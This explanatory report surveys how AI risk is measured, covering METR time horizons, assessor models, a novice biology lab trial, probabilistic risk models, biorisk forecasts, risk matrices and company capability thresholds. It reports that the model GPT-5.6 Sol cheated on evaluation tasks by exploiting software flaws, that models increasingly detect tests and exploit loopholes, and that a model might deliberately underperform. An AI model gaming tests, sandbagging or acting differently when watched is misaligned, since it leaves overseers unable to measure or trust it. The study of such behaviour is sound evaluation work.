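The standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, suits someone who wants to know what Sol will accomplish without cheating. But Sol might also have been able to solve those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes credits Sol with solving problems it bypassed. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

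METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. They may well be right, but the time horizon contributed little to them. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

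The cheating is evidence of a propensity to break rules, and some of it took real skill at finding flaws in software. Under the standard rule, cheating only lowers the capability score, which hides both the propensity and the skill.

Other recent models are also too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker in May 2026. In mid-August, the model was still the tracker's latest addition.

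*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a newer model and uses a different measure, the length of task the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, and Astra again came close to exhausting the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They correctly predicted that horizons would grow but, if the new estimate is roughly correct, expected the growth years too late.

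### Predicting success on a single task

A time horizon summarises more than a thousand attempts in one number, but the pharmacy would rather know whether its chatbot will answer the next question correctly. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues argue that forecasters should predict "validity indicators", measurable outcomes such as whether an answer is correct or safe. They advise against trying to predict everything a generative model will produce, because the point of such a model is to produce something new.

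One way to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly is to train a second model, called an assessor. *PredictaBoard* (2025) defines an assessor as a function that takes a question and returns the probability that the first model's answer will be valid. The assessor doesn't have to be able to answer the question itself, because it only has to learn from past results which kinds of question the first model gets wrong.

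An average test score doesn't show which questions a model will answer correctly, and is a poor guide to how the model will score on other tests. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated benchmark questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used a language model to apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

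A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This is similar to a time horizon, but with 18 dimensions instead of one. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however strong it is on the other scales, so the scores can be used to explain the failure as well as predict it.

The researchers trained an assessor for each of 15 language models to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the demand ratings and a measure of how easy each answer was to guess. They compared these assessors with two alternatives that used the text of the question: a fine-tuned language model, and a simpler method based on numerical summaries of the words. They scored all three by AUROC, the probability that an assessor assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model got right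 than to one it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but better on unfamiliar ones. They were also well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and observed success rates of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unfamiliar benchmarks. So the assessors could forecast fairly well how many questions a model would get right on a new benchmark, but only moderately well which ones.

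The decline was steepest for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, which an assessor needs in order to learn where a strong model fails. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so the shortage has probably worsened.

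*Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This accuracy is a different measure from the AUROC in the 2025 preprint, which for GPT-4o is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar ones.

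An assessor could pick out the questions that a pharmacist should answer, which an overall failure rate of 0.2% cannot do. However, the study tested predictions of success on benchmark questions, not predictions of harm. Its scales cover abilities but not propensities, although the researchers invite others to add them. Customers' questions would also be closer to an unfamiliar benchmark than to a familiar task, so the pharmacy should expect the weaker results until it has trained and checked an assessor on its own records.

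### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Even a perfect forecast of a model's answers would not show what people can do with them. This limitation matters most for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop such weapons. The tests mostly measure knowledge and planning on a screen, but laboratory work also takes manual skill.

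In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured capability with one layer of safeguards removed.

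The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The result surprised almost everyone who made a forecast, including the subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) in a companion survey.

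| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and superforecasters' forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the forecast rate, about 21 people with AI would have finished, but only four did, which is strong evidence that the task was much harder than the experts thought. The forecasters also expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which falls within the trial's 95% interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). The trial is only weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

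Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Partial progress also suggests a benefit, since a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group. Overall, AI probably helped a little, mostly with getting started.

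The researchers chose the models in the trial because of their very high scores on biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, overstate how useful a model is to a beginner. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and people with AI requested the right materials about as often as people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, those who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

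The trial is better evidence about the benchmarks of its time than about today's risk. Most of the work used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Developers have since released several stronger generations. The work was also easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. They warn against treating the result as a worst case.

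The trial also could not show whether higher-scoring models help people more, because it compared AI with no AI and let participants switch freely between models. Testing whether benchmark scores predict how much a model helps people would take several groups, each using a model with a different score. With completion rates near 6%, such a trial would need far more than 153 people.

### Errors in real conversations

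Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why test results from before release may not carry over to real use. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and they more often exploit loopholes in tests, as Sol did. Their abilities are also "jagged", meaning that they can solve some very hard problems and fail at simpler ones. A good score on difficult questions therefore doesn't guarantee good answers to the easy questions that users mostly ask chatbots.

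In their medical example, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. The example does not show how well benchmark results predict safe answers. To measure that, we would need the share of answers that were unsafe, counted separately from the ambiguous ones, for both these models and models with lower scores. To estimate harm, we would also need to know how many patients acted on the bad answers.

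The same review cites research in which models tuned for warmth made more errors. A pharmacy could easily run into this problem if it chose a model for its high medical score and then had someone make it friendlier, because the score would apply only to the original version. Retesting the friendlier version would help only if the test included the kinds of conversation in which warmth leads to errors, such as one with a worried customer who has already decided to take a second dose and wants to hear that it's fine.

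## Probabilities of harm from risk models

To estimate harm from a test score, someone has to estimate how many people try to misuse a system, how often its safeguards stop them, and what the rest manage to do. A risk model sets these events out as a chain or network and gives each step a probability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability score is only an input to such a model, and that most published attempts to estimate AI risk go no further than that score.

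### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often attackers will use an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers. It expects 50 attempts a year. In 10% of them the model is able to give material help, the safeguards fail to block that help 5% of the time, and 2% of the attackers who receive it succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is

50 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.005 a year

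or one every 200 years.

Each probability has to be estimated for cases where the earlier steps have already happened. The 2% is the success rate among attackers who got past the safeguards, and they are probably more skilled than the rest. If the regulator used the success rate of all attackers, its estimate would probably be too low.

The 0.005 may include harm that would have happened without AI. On these figures, attackers get help from AI in one attempt every four years. If 1% of those attempts would have succeeded anyway, half of the 0.005 is not due to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a baseline risk without AI first, then subtract it from the risk with AI to get the marginal risk.

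The regulator would also be unsure of its inputs. Suppose each of the three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 7, which gives a range from one attack in 1,300 years to one in 30. If all three errors are in the same direction, the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the range is from one attack in 5,400 years to one in seven. This can easily happen, for example when one over-optimistic expert supplied all three numbers.

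Uncertainty also raises the expected harm, because a true rate 27 times higher than the best guess adds far more attacks than a rate 27 times lower removes. If each factor-of-3 range is a 95% interval and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected rate is 0.008 attacks a year if the errors are independent and 0.021 if they move together. The second figure is four times what the regulator got by multiplying its best guesses.

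### Comparison with a tolerable level

Suppose the regulator's limit is one such attack per century, or 0.01 a year. The best guess of 0.005 is below the limit. If the errors are independent, the average is also below it, but the upper end of the range is above it. If the errors are correlated, the average is above it too. The regulator should therefore decide which figure the limit applies to before seeing the results.

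Aviation has had numerical limits for decades. Murray and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 114,155 years of continuous flying. Touzet and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could similarly compare developers' risk models with limits set in advance, but leave the choice of limit to policymakers.

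A limit on total risk can't be applied directly to one scenario. If hospital attacks make up a tenth of the cyber risk the regulator worries about, their share of a total limit of 0.01 is 0.001, and the system fails because its best-guess risk estimate is above that share. Murray and colleagues found that they had to describe each scenario narrowly before experts could estimate it, so covering the total would take many more risk models.

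### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers usually draw a risk model as a tree. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. For independent causes with probabilities p and q, the probability that both happen is pq, and the probability that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

In the pharmacy's fault tree, the harm is a patient taking a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice. The wrong dose can come from the model, in 2% of conversations about doses, or from an out-of-date entry in the drug database, in 1%, which gives a combined probability of 2.98%. For harm to follow, the filter must also miss the error (10%) and the patient must take the dose (20%), so the probability of harm is about 6 in 10,000 conversations about doses.

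The fault tree is useful even without the numbers. Engineers look for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. The pharmacy's tree has two, one starting with an error in the model and the other with an error in the database. Both include the filter missing the error, so a better filter would reduce the risk from either source.

An event tree works forwards from one initial event. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, gives the example of a nuclear plant losing its coolant, after which each safety system either works or fails. For the pharmacy, the tree might start with 1,000 wrong doses. The filter catches 900, 80 patients notice the mistake on the label, and 20 take the dose, of whom 19 recover at home and one goes to hospital. Unlike the fault tree for a single harm, the event tree separates outcomes by severity.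 Analysts can join the two trees around a central event to form a bow-tie, with causes on the left and consequences on the right.

These methods work well for a power grid, because engineers know how transformers and breakers connect and how often they fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a neural network has no such parts. It may also fail in ways that nobody drew on the tree, and its behaviour can change with the next update. The tree can still describe the filter, the database and the patient, but the probability for the network has to come from behavioural tests or judgement. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch also gives the wrong result if a single fault can defeat several steps.

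Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose probability bands, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000", instead of exact probabilities, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Bands better reflect what the assessors know, but the uncertainty grows quickly when they are multiplied. If three steps each have a band that spans a factor of ten, their product spans a factor of 1,000.

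### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo sampling

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events with arrows pointing to it. It can include a factor that affects several steps, which a simple chain leaves out. Suppose half of the hospital's attackers are skilled. They get past the safeguards 9% of the time, and 3.6% of those who do go on to succeed. For unskilled attackers, the figures are 1% and 0.4%. The averages are still 5% and 2%, which multiply to 0.1%, but the true chance of passing both steps is 0.164%. A network with an arrow from skill to each step gives the correct figure.

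Analysts can also update a Bayesian network as evidence arrives. Suppose the experts' opinion of the safeguards counts about as much as having seen them fail once in 20 attempts. If testers then make 80 more attempts and the safeguards hold every time, the combined estimate is one failure in 100 attempts, and the expected number of hospital attacks falls from 0.005 to 0.001 a year.

Events in a network can have more than two outcomes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a network for phishing in which the increase caused by AI has four possible levels. The probabilities of these levels may depend on what AI tools are available and how well defenders detect phishing messages. Analysts can use the network to calculate the chance of crossing a risk threshold.

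When the inputs are ranges, analysts usually combine them by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws one value at random from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the final figure is. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout the run. Mixing experts within a run would let their errors cancel and make the result look more certain than it is.

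For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the damage from an attack, they calculate the mean as

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6

where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value. If an expert thinks an attack most likely costs $20,000 but could cost anything from $10,000 to $120,000, the mean is $35,000. An analyst who used only the best guess would underestimate the expected damage by more than 40%.

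### How experts turn benchmark scores into probabilities

The hospital's probabilities are invented, but a real model needs a source for its numbers. Many of the researchers who developed the methodology work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They break the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as gaining access to a network or stealing passwords.

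The estimates of how AI changes these numbers use two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. An expert looks at one benchmark task and, assuming it is the hardest a model can solve, estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to the model is to complete a particular step of the attack. Estimates for five tasks of increasing difficulty give a rough curve relating benchmark score to probability.

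The experts follow a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their answers separately. The work is slow, because a single scenario took 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. Only nine of the 43 people invited took part, and they covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

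On these estimates, AI available in October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The phishing result should be treated with caution because neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people. AI appeared to reduce the risk in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. Murray and colleagues suspect that this came partly from the simulated experts, which often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Removing the long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so the choice of estimator can change whether AI appears to raise or lower the risk.

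In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After multiplying all the estimates together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'.

The human experts were not always consistent either. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. Experts who were far from the group's average should also have given wider ranges if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some of the outliers were probably overconfident.

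Reviewers can catch some bad inputs. In a separate experiment, the researchers falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. He objected to all three false ones. This is a good sign for the review process, but one reviewer catching large errors is weak evidence that the remaining numbers were right.

### Incident counts and their missing denominators

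Records of real harm ought to be better evidence than expert judgement. Incident databases collect reports of AI systems causing harm, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times people used each system. Suppose a database lists 40 dangerous answers from one pharmacy chatbot and 10 from another. If the first had 20 million conversations and the second had one million, the rates are 2 and 10 per million conversations. The second chatbot has fewer reports, but its rate is five times as high.

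The number of reported dangerous answers depends on whether customers notice and report them. If customers report one dangerous answer in 20, reported rates of 2 and 10 per million mean true rates of 40 and 200 per million. If customers report more often after a newspaper covers the problem, the count will rise even though the chatbot has not changed.

The success rate of cyberattacks is hard to estimate because the number of attempts is unknown. Thirty known break-ins mean a success rate of 30% if there were 100 attempts and 0.3% if there were 10,000. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish very little, and usually only about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations and cannot report attacks they never detected. Different sources gave widely different values for the same statistic. Reports of attacks involving AI are even scarcer and describe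 older models, so the researchers used historical data for the baseline but relied on experts to estimate the effect of AI.

Developers could fill part of this gap, because they know how many conversations their systems have. They would still need a way to find harms that happen after a conversation ends.

### Published estimates of catastrophic harm

Several researchers have estimated the chance that AI will help somebody cause an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a simple model from historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. He assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. The model then gives 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. This figure is an average over many years with no epidemic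 and a rare year with about 1.4 million additional deaths.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on how the risk would change if AI reached various levels of ability, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), the companion survey to the novice laboratory trial, asked 77 people a similar question.

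| Source | Harm | Starting estimate | Assumed AI ability | Estimate with that ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker, per year | 0.15% | 10 points more graduates can make a virus, and AI helps plan the attack | 1.0% |
| Williams, Righetti and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
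| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% | 25% of novices succeed in the laboratory with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |

The estimates look fairly similar, but they aren't independent, since Righetti worked on two of them. They also differ in how much AI raises the risk. In Righetti's model, a 10-point rise in the number of capable graduates multiplies the risk by nearly seven. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert thought the risk would only rise about fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. The same experts expected the risk to fall back to 0.4% if AI companies prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

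Median estimates leave out most of the disagreement among forecasters. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. A government might reasonably spend its money elsewhere if it believed the first group, but would treat the problem as urgent if it believed the second. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers, which may reflect better information or a tendency to move towards the group.

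*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger survey, of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts estimated that, if current trends continue, 18 of these risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. By comparison, an epidemic risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5% over five years.

Part of the gap comes from the larger survey's definition of a catastrophe, which is either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It is also unclear how to combine the answers for the 18 risks. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same disaster.

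### The charge of false precision

A figure such as 0.3% looks like a measurement even when it is the middle of guesses that differ by a factor of 200. Touzet and colleagues warn of "quantitative bias", which means giving numbers too much weight because they seem precise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that experts disagree about the structure of catastrophic risk scenarios as well as their probabilities.

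Defenders of risk models reply that verbal ratings are worse. If one expert calls a risk "significant" and another calls it "moderate", it is hard to tell whether they disagree, but if they give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 for the same step, they can discuss that step and look for evidence about it. Murray and colleagues add that it is almost impossible to show that a forecast of a "significant" rise in damage was wrong, unlike a forecast of a tenfold rise.

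This is a good argument for building the models, but not for trusting their results. Ranges account only for uncertainty about the inputs, not for routes to harm that the modellers left out, and Murray and colleagues set the probability of such routes to zero for simplicity. They also think their method probably underestimates risk when rare attacks do enormous damage. Their cyber models, however, assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates, and nobody knows which of all these errors is largest.

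The benchmark score may also be wrong. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that depends on the score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty, if included, would outweigh any other in their models. METR's difficulty in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the problem could be large.

For now, they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. Using the results this way seems reasonable where the human experts broadly agree. It is harder to defend for the eight scenarios that rely on simulated experts, because the simulated and human estimates differed so much on the one scenario that both groups assessed.

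### Checks against outcomes

Nobody appears to have checked any of these probabilities of harm against what later happened. Murray and colleagues compared human experts with simulated ones, but they acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Researchers have been able to check a few of the inputs, and experts estimated them poorly. In the laboratory trial, about 5% of novices succeeded with AI, but most forecasters predicted a higher figure. Superforecasters predicted 16% and virologists 40%, though the groups were small and the difference between them could be due to chance.

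Experts underestimated how quickly AI's benchmark scores would rise. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The later panel made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI would help a beginner. In a risk model that multiplies the two estimates, such errors could partly cancel and produce a plausible result even though both estimates were wrong.

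The median expert had said that the epidemic risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. After AI passed it, the panel in the laboratory survey still gave a median of 0.3%. The panels and questions were different, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that people don't reliably update their estimates in the way they said they would.

Ten years without such an epidemic would do very little to show which of the epidemic estimates is better. The chance of such a decade is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%.

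Researchers can test a risk model's inputs more quickly than its probabilities of harm. After seeing the results of a trial of novices with AI, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before similar studies in cybersecurity begin.

Cyberattacks also happen often enough for some forecasts of harm to be testable. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the average criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. The researchers think security companies could detect a rise that large. Proving that AI caused it would be harder, because AI models, criminals' methods and victims' defences would all have changed in the meantime.

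## Severity scales, thresholds and expert ratings

Companies mostly describe their largest risks in words, because probabilities of catastrophe are hard to estimate and check. For example, Anthropic calls a risk "low", and OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical". Someone still has to decide what each word means and what evidence would justify using it.

### Levels of severity

The simplest qualitative metric is a list of levels with a description of each. The pharmacy could sort its chatbot's wrong answers into five levels: no effect, discomfort that passes, harm that needs treatment, permanent injury, and death. This ranks the harms without anyone having to say how many cases of discomfort are as bad as one death. The descriptions need to be specific, because two pharmacists could disagree about whether a harm was "serious" but will usually agree about whether the patient went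 to hospital.

Descriptions can also cover what a failure rate leaves out, such as the user's intent. A worried parent and a poisoner might ask the same question about a lethal dose and get the same answer. *The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025) describes a chart that Scale AI's security manager devised to account for intent. One axis runs from benevolent to hostile users, and the other from minor to catastrophic responsibilities for the system. A request for a grandmother's secret napalm recipe counts as hostile. A newer version adds a third axis for how independently the AI acts, so a model moves up a tier when someone gives it a web browser and a code interpreter. The chart is useful for sorting requests, but it has no axis for likelihood, so it can't show how often harm will follow.

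Reversibility is another example, since a clinic can rebook a wrong appointment but cannot recall a leaked medical record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, possibly for this reason. Some harms also have no agreed unit. Nobody knows how many privacy breaches are as bad as one biased hiring decision. A committee can still place both on a scale, but their order depends on the committee's values, which it should state.

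### How a risk matrix can mislead

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each square has a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". The smallest version has two levels on each side. For example, if the cut-offs are a 10% chance and a loss of $10 million, a risk above both is high, a risk above only one is medium, and a risk below both is low.

| Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
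|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | $11 million | High | $1.21 million |
| 9% | $100 million | Medium | $9 million |
| 1% | $20 million | Medium | $0.2 million |
| 9% | $9 million | Low | $0.81 million |

The 9% chance of losing $100 million has about seven times the expected loss of the risk rated high. The risk rated low has four times the expected loss of the $20 million risk, which is rated medium. These errors arise because the matrix treats losses of $11 million and $100 million as the same, but probabilities of 9% and 11% as different.

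*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox, showed that a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more likely risks tend to be less severe. AI risks probably follow that pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and catastrophes are rare. Adding more levels to the matrix makes the errors smaller, but two very different risks can still fall in the same cell.

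Some organisations number the levels from 1 to 5 and multiply likelihood by severity, which creates a further problem. If each step on either scale means a tenfold increase, a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 has the same expected loss as one with 3 and 3, but their scores are 5 and 9. Adding the numbers would give 6 for both. Multiplying therefore ranks rare catastrophes below more likely but less severe risks with the same expected loss.

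### Agreement between raters

Two people using the same scale may rate the same case differently. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two pharmacists each label 10 of 100 chatbot errors as serious, but only five errors are on both lists. They agree on 90 of the 100 errors, even though each rejects half of the other's serious cases. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44.

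Words for probability are especially unreliable. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

There is much less evidence about how well raters of AI risk agree. Numerical forecasts of an AI-enabled outbreak suggest that they can disagree widely, since the top quarter of forecasters gave probabilities at least 200 times those of the bottom quarter. Two forecasters this far apart could both write "low" and appear to agree. Agreement on company ratings is even harder to study, because usually only the company rates its own models.

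*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) points out that assessors often have an incentive to choose a low rating, since a higher one may delay a release or require spending on controls. It adds that the first estimate anyone suggests tends to anchor the rest. The paper proposes replacing general questions about likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors. For bias, an assessor asks whether anyone has tested the system for it, whether the application is new, and how often such incidents have happened before, instead of how likely the system is to be biased.

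This should make assessors more consistent when the answer is a matter of record, such as whether somebody ran a test. It will help less with factors such as "model complexity level", which still require judgement. Murphy and Matthews also add the scores together, so excellent paperwork could offset a poor result on a more important factor. Two assessors who follow the procedure carefully could still agree on the wrong score.

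### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for its models. A model's hacking ability is "High" if the model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

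OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) records that it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. A model might be rated High because it demonstrated the ability, or as a precaution because tests could not rule it out, so anyone comparing two ratings needs to know the basis for each.

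The Critical rating also describes Astra's full capabilities, which customers may not be able to use. OpenAI limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A buyer would need evidence of how well those safeguards work to estimate the risk of the public version.

Anthropic has two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the CB-2 evidence that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Teams used the model for 16 hours on two harmless stand-ins for weapons work, one with viruses that infect bacteria and the other with rare-earth elements.

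Thirteen of 16 participants in the virus scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report from any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 made pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

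Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that Anthropic did not make clear what higher number would have changed the decision. The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, while feasibility stayed low. If the next model saves 30 days and scores 4, Anthropic could justify either decision.

### How Anthropic argues for an overall rating

An overall rating covers more than one ability. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report considers misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings. It makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient. This kind of argument can draw on training methods, monitoring and past experience, none of which would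 fit into a single failure rate.

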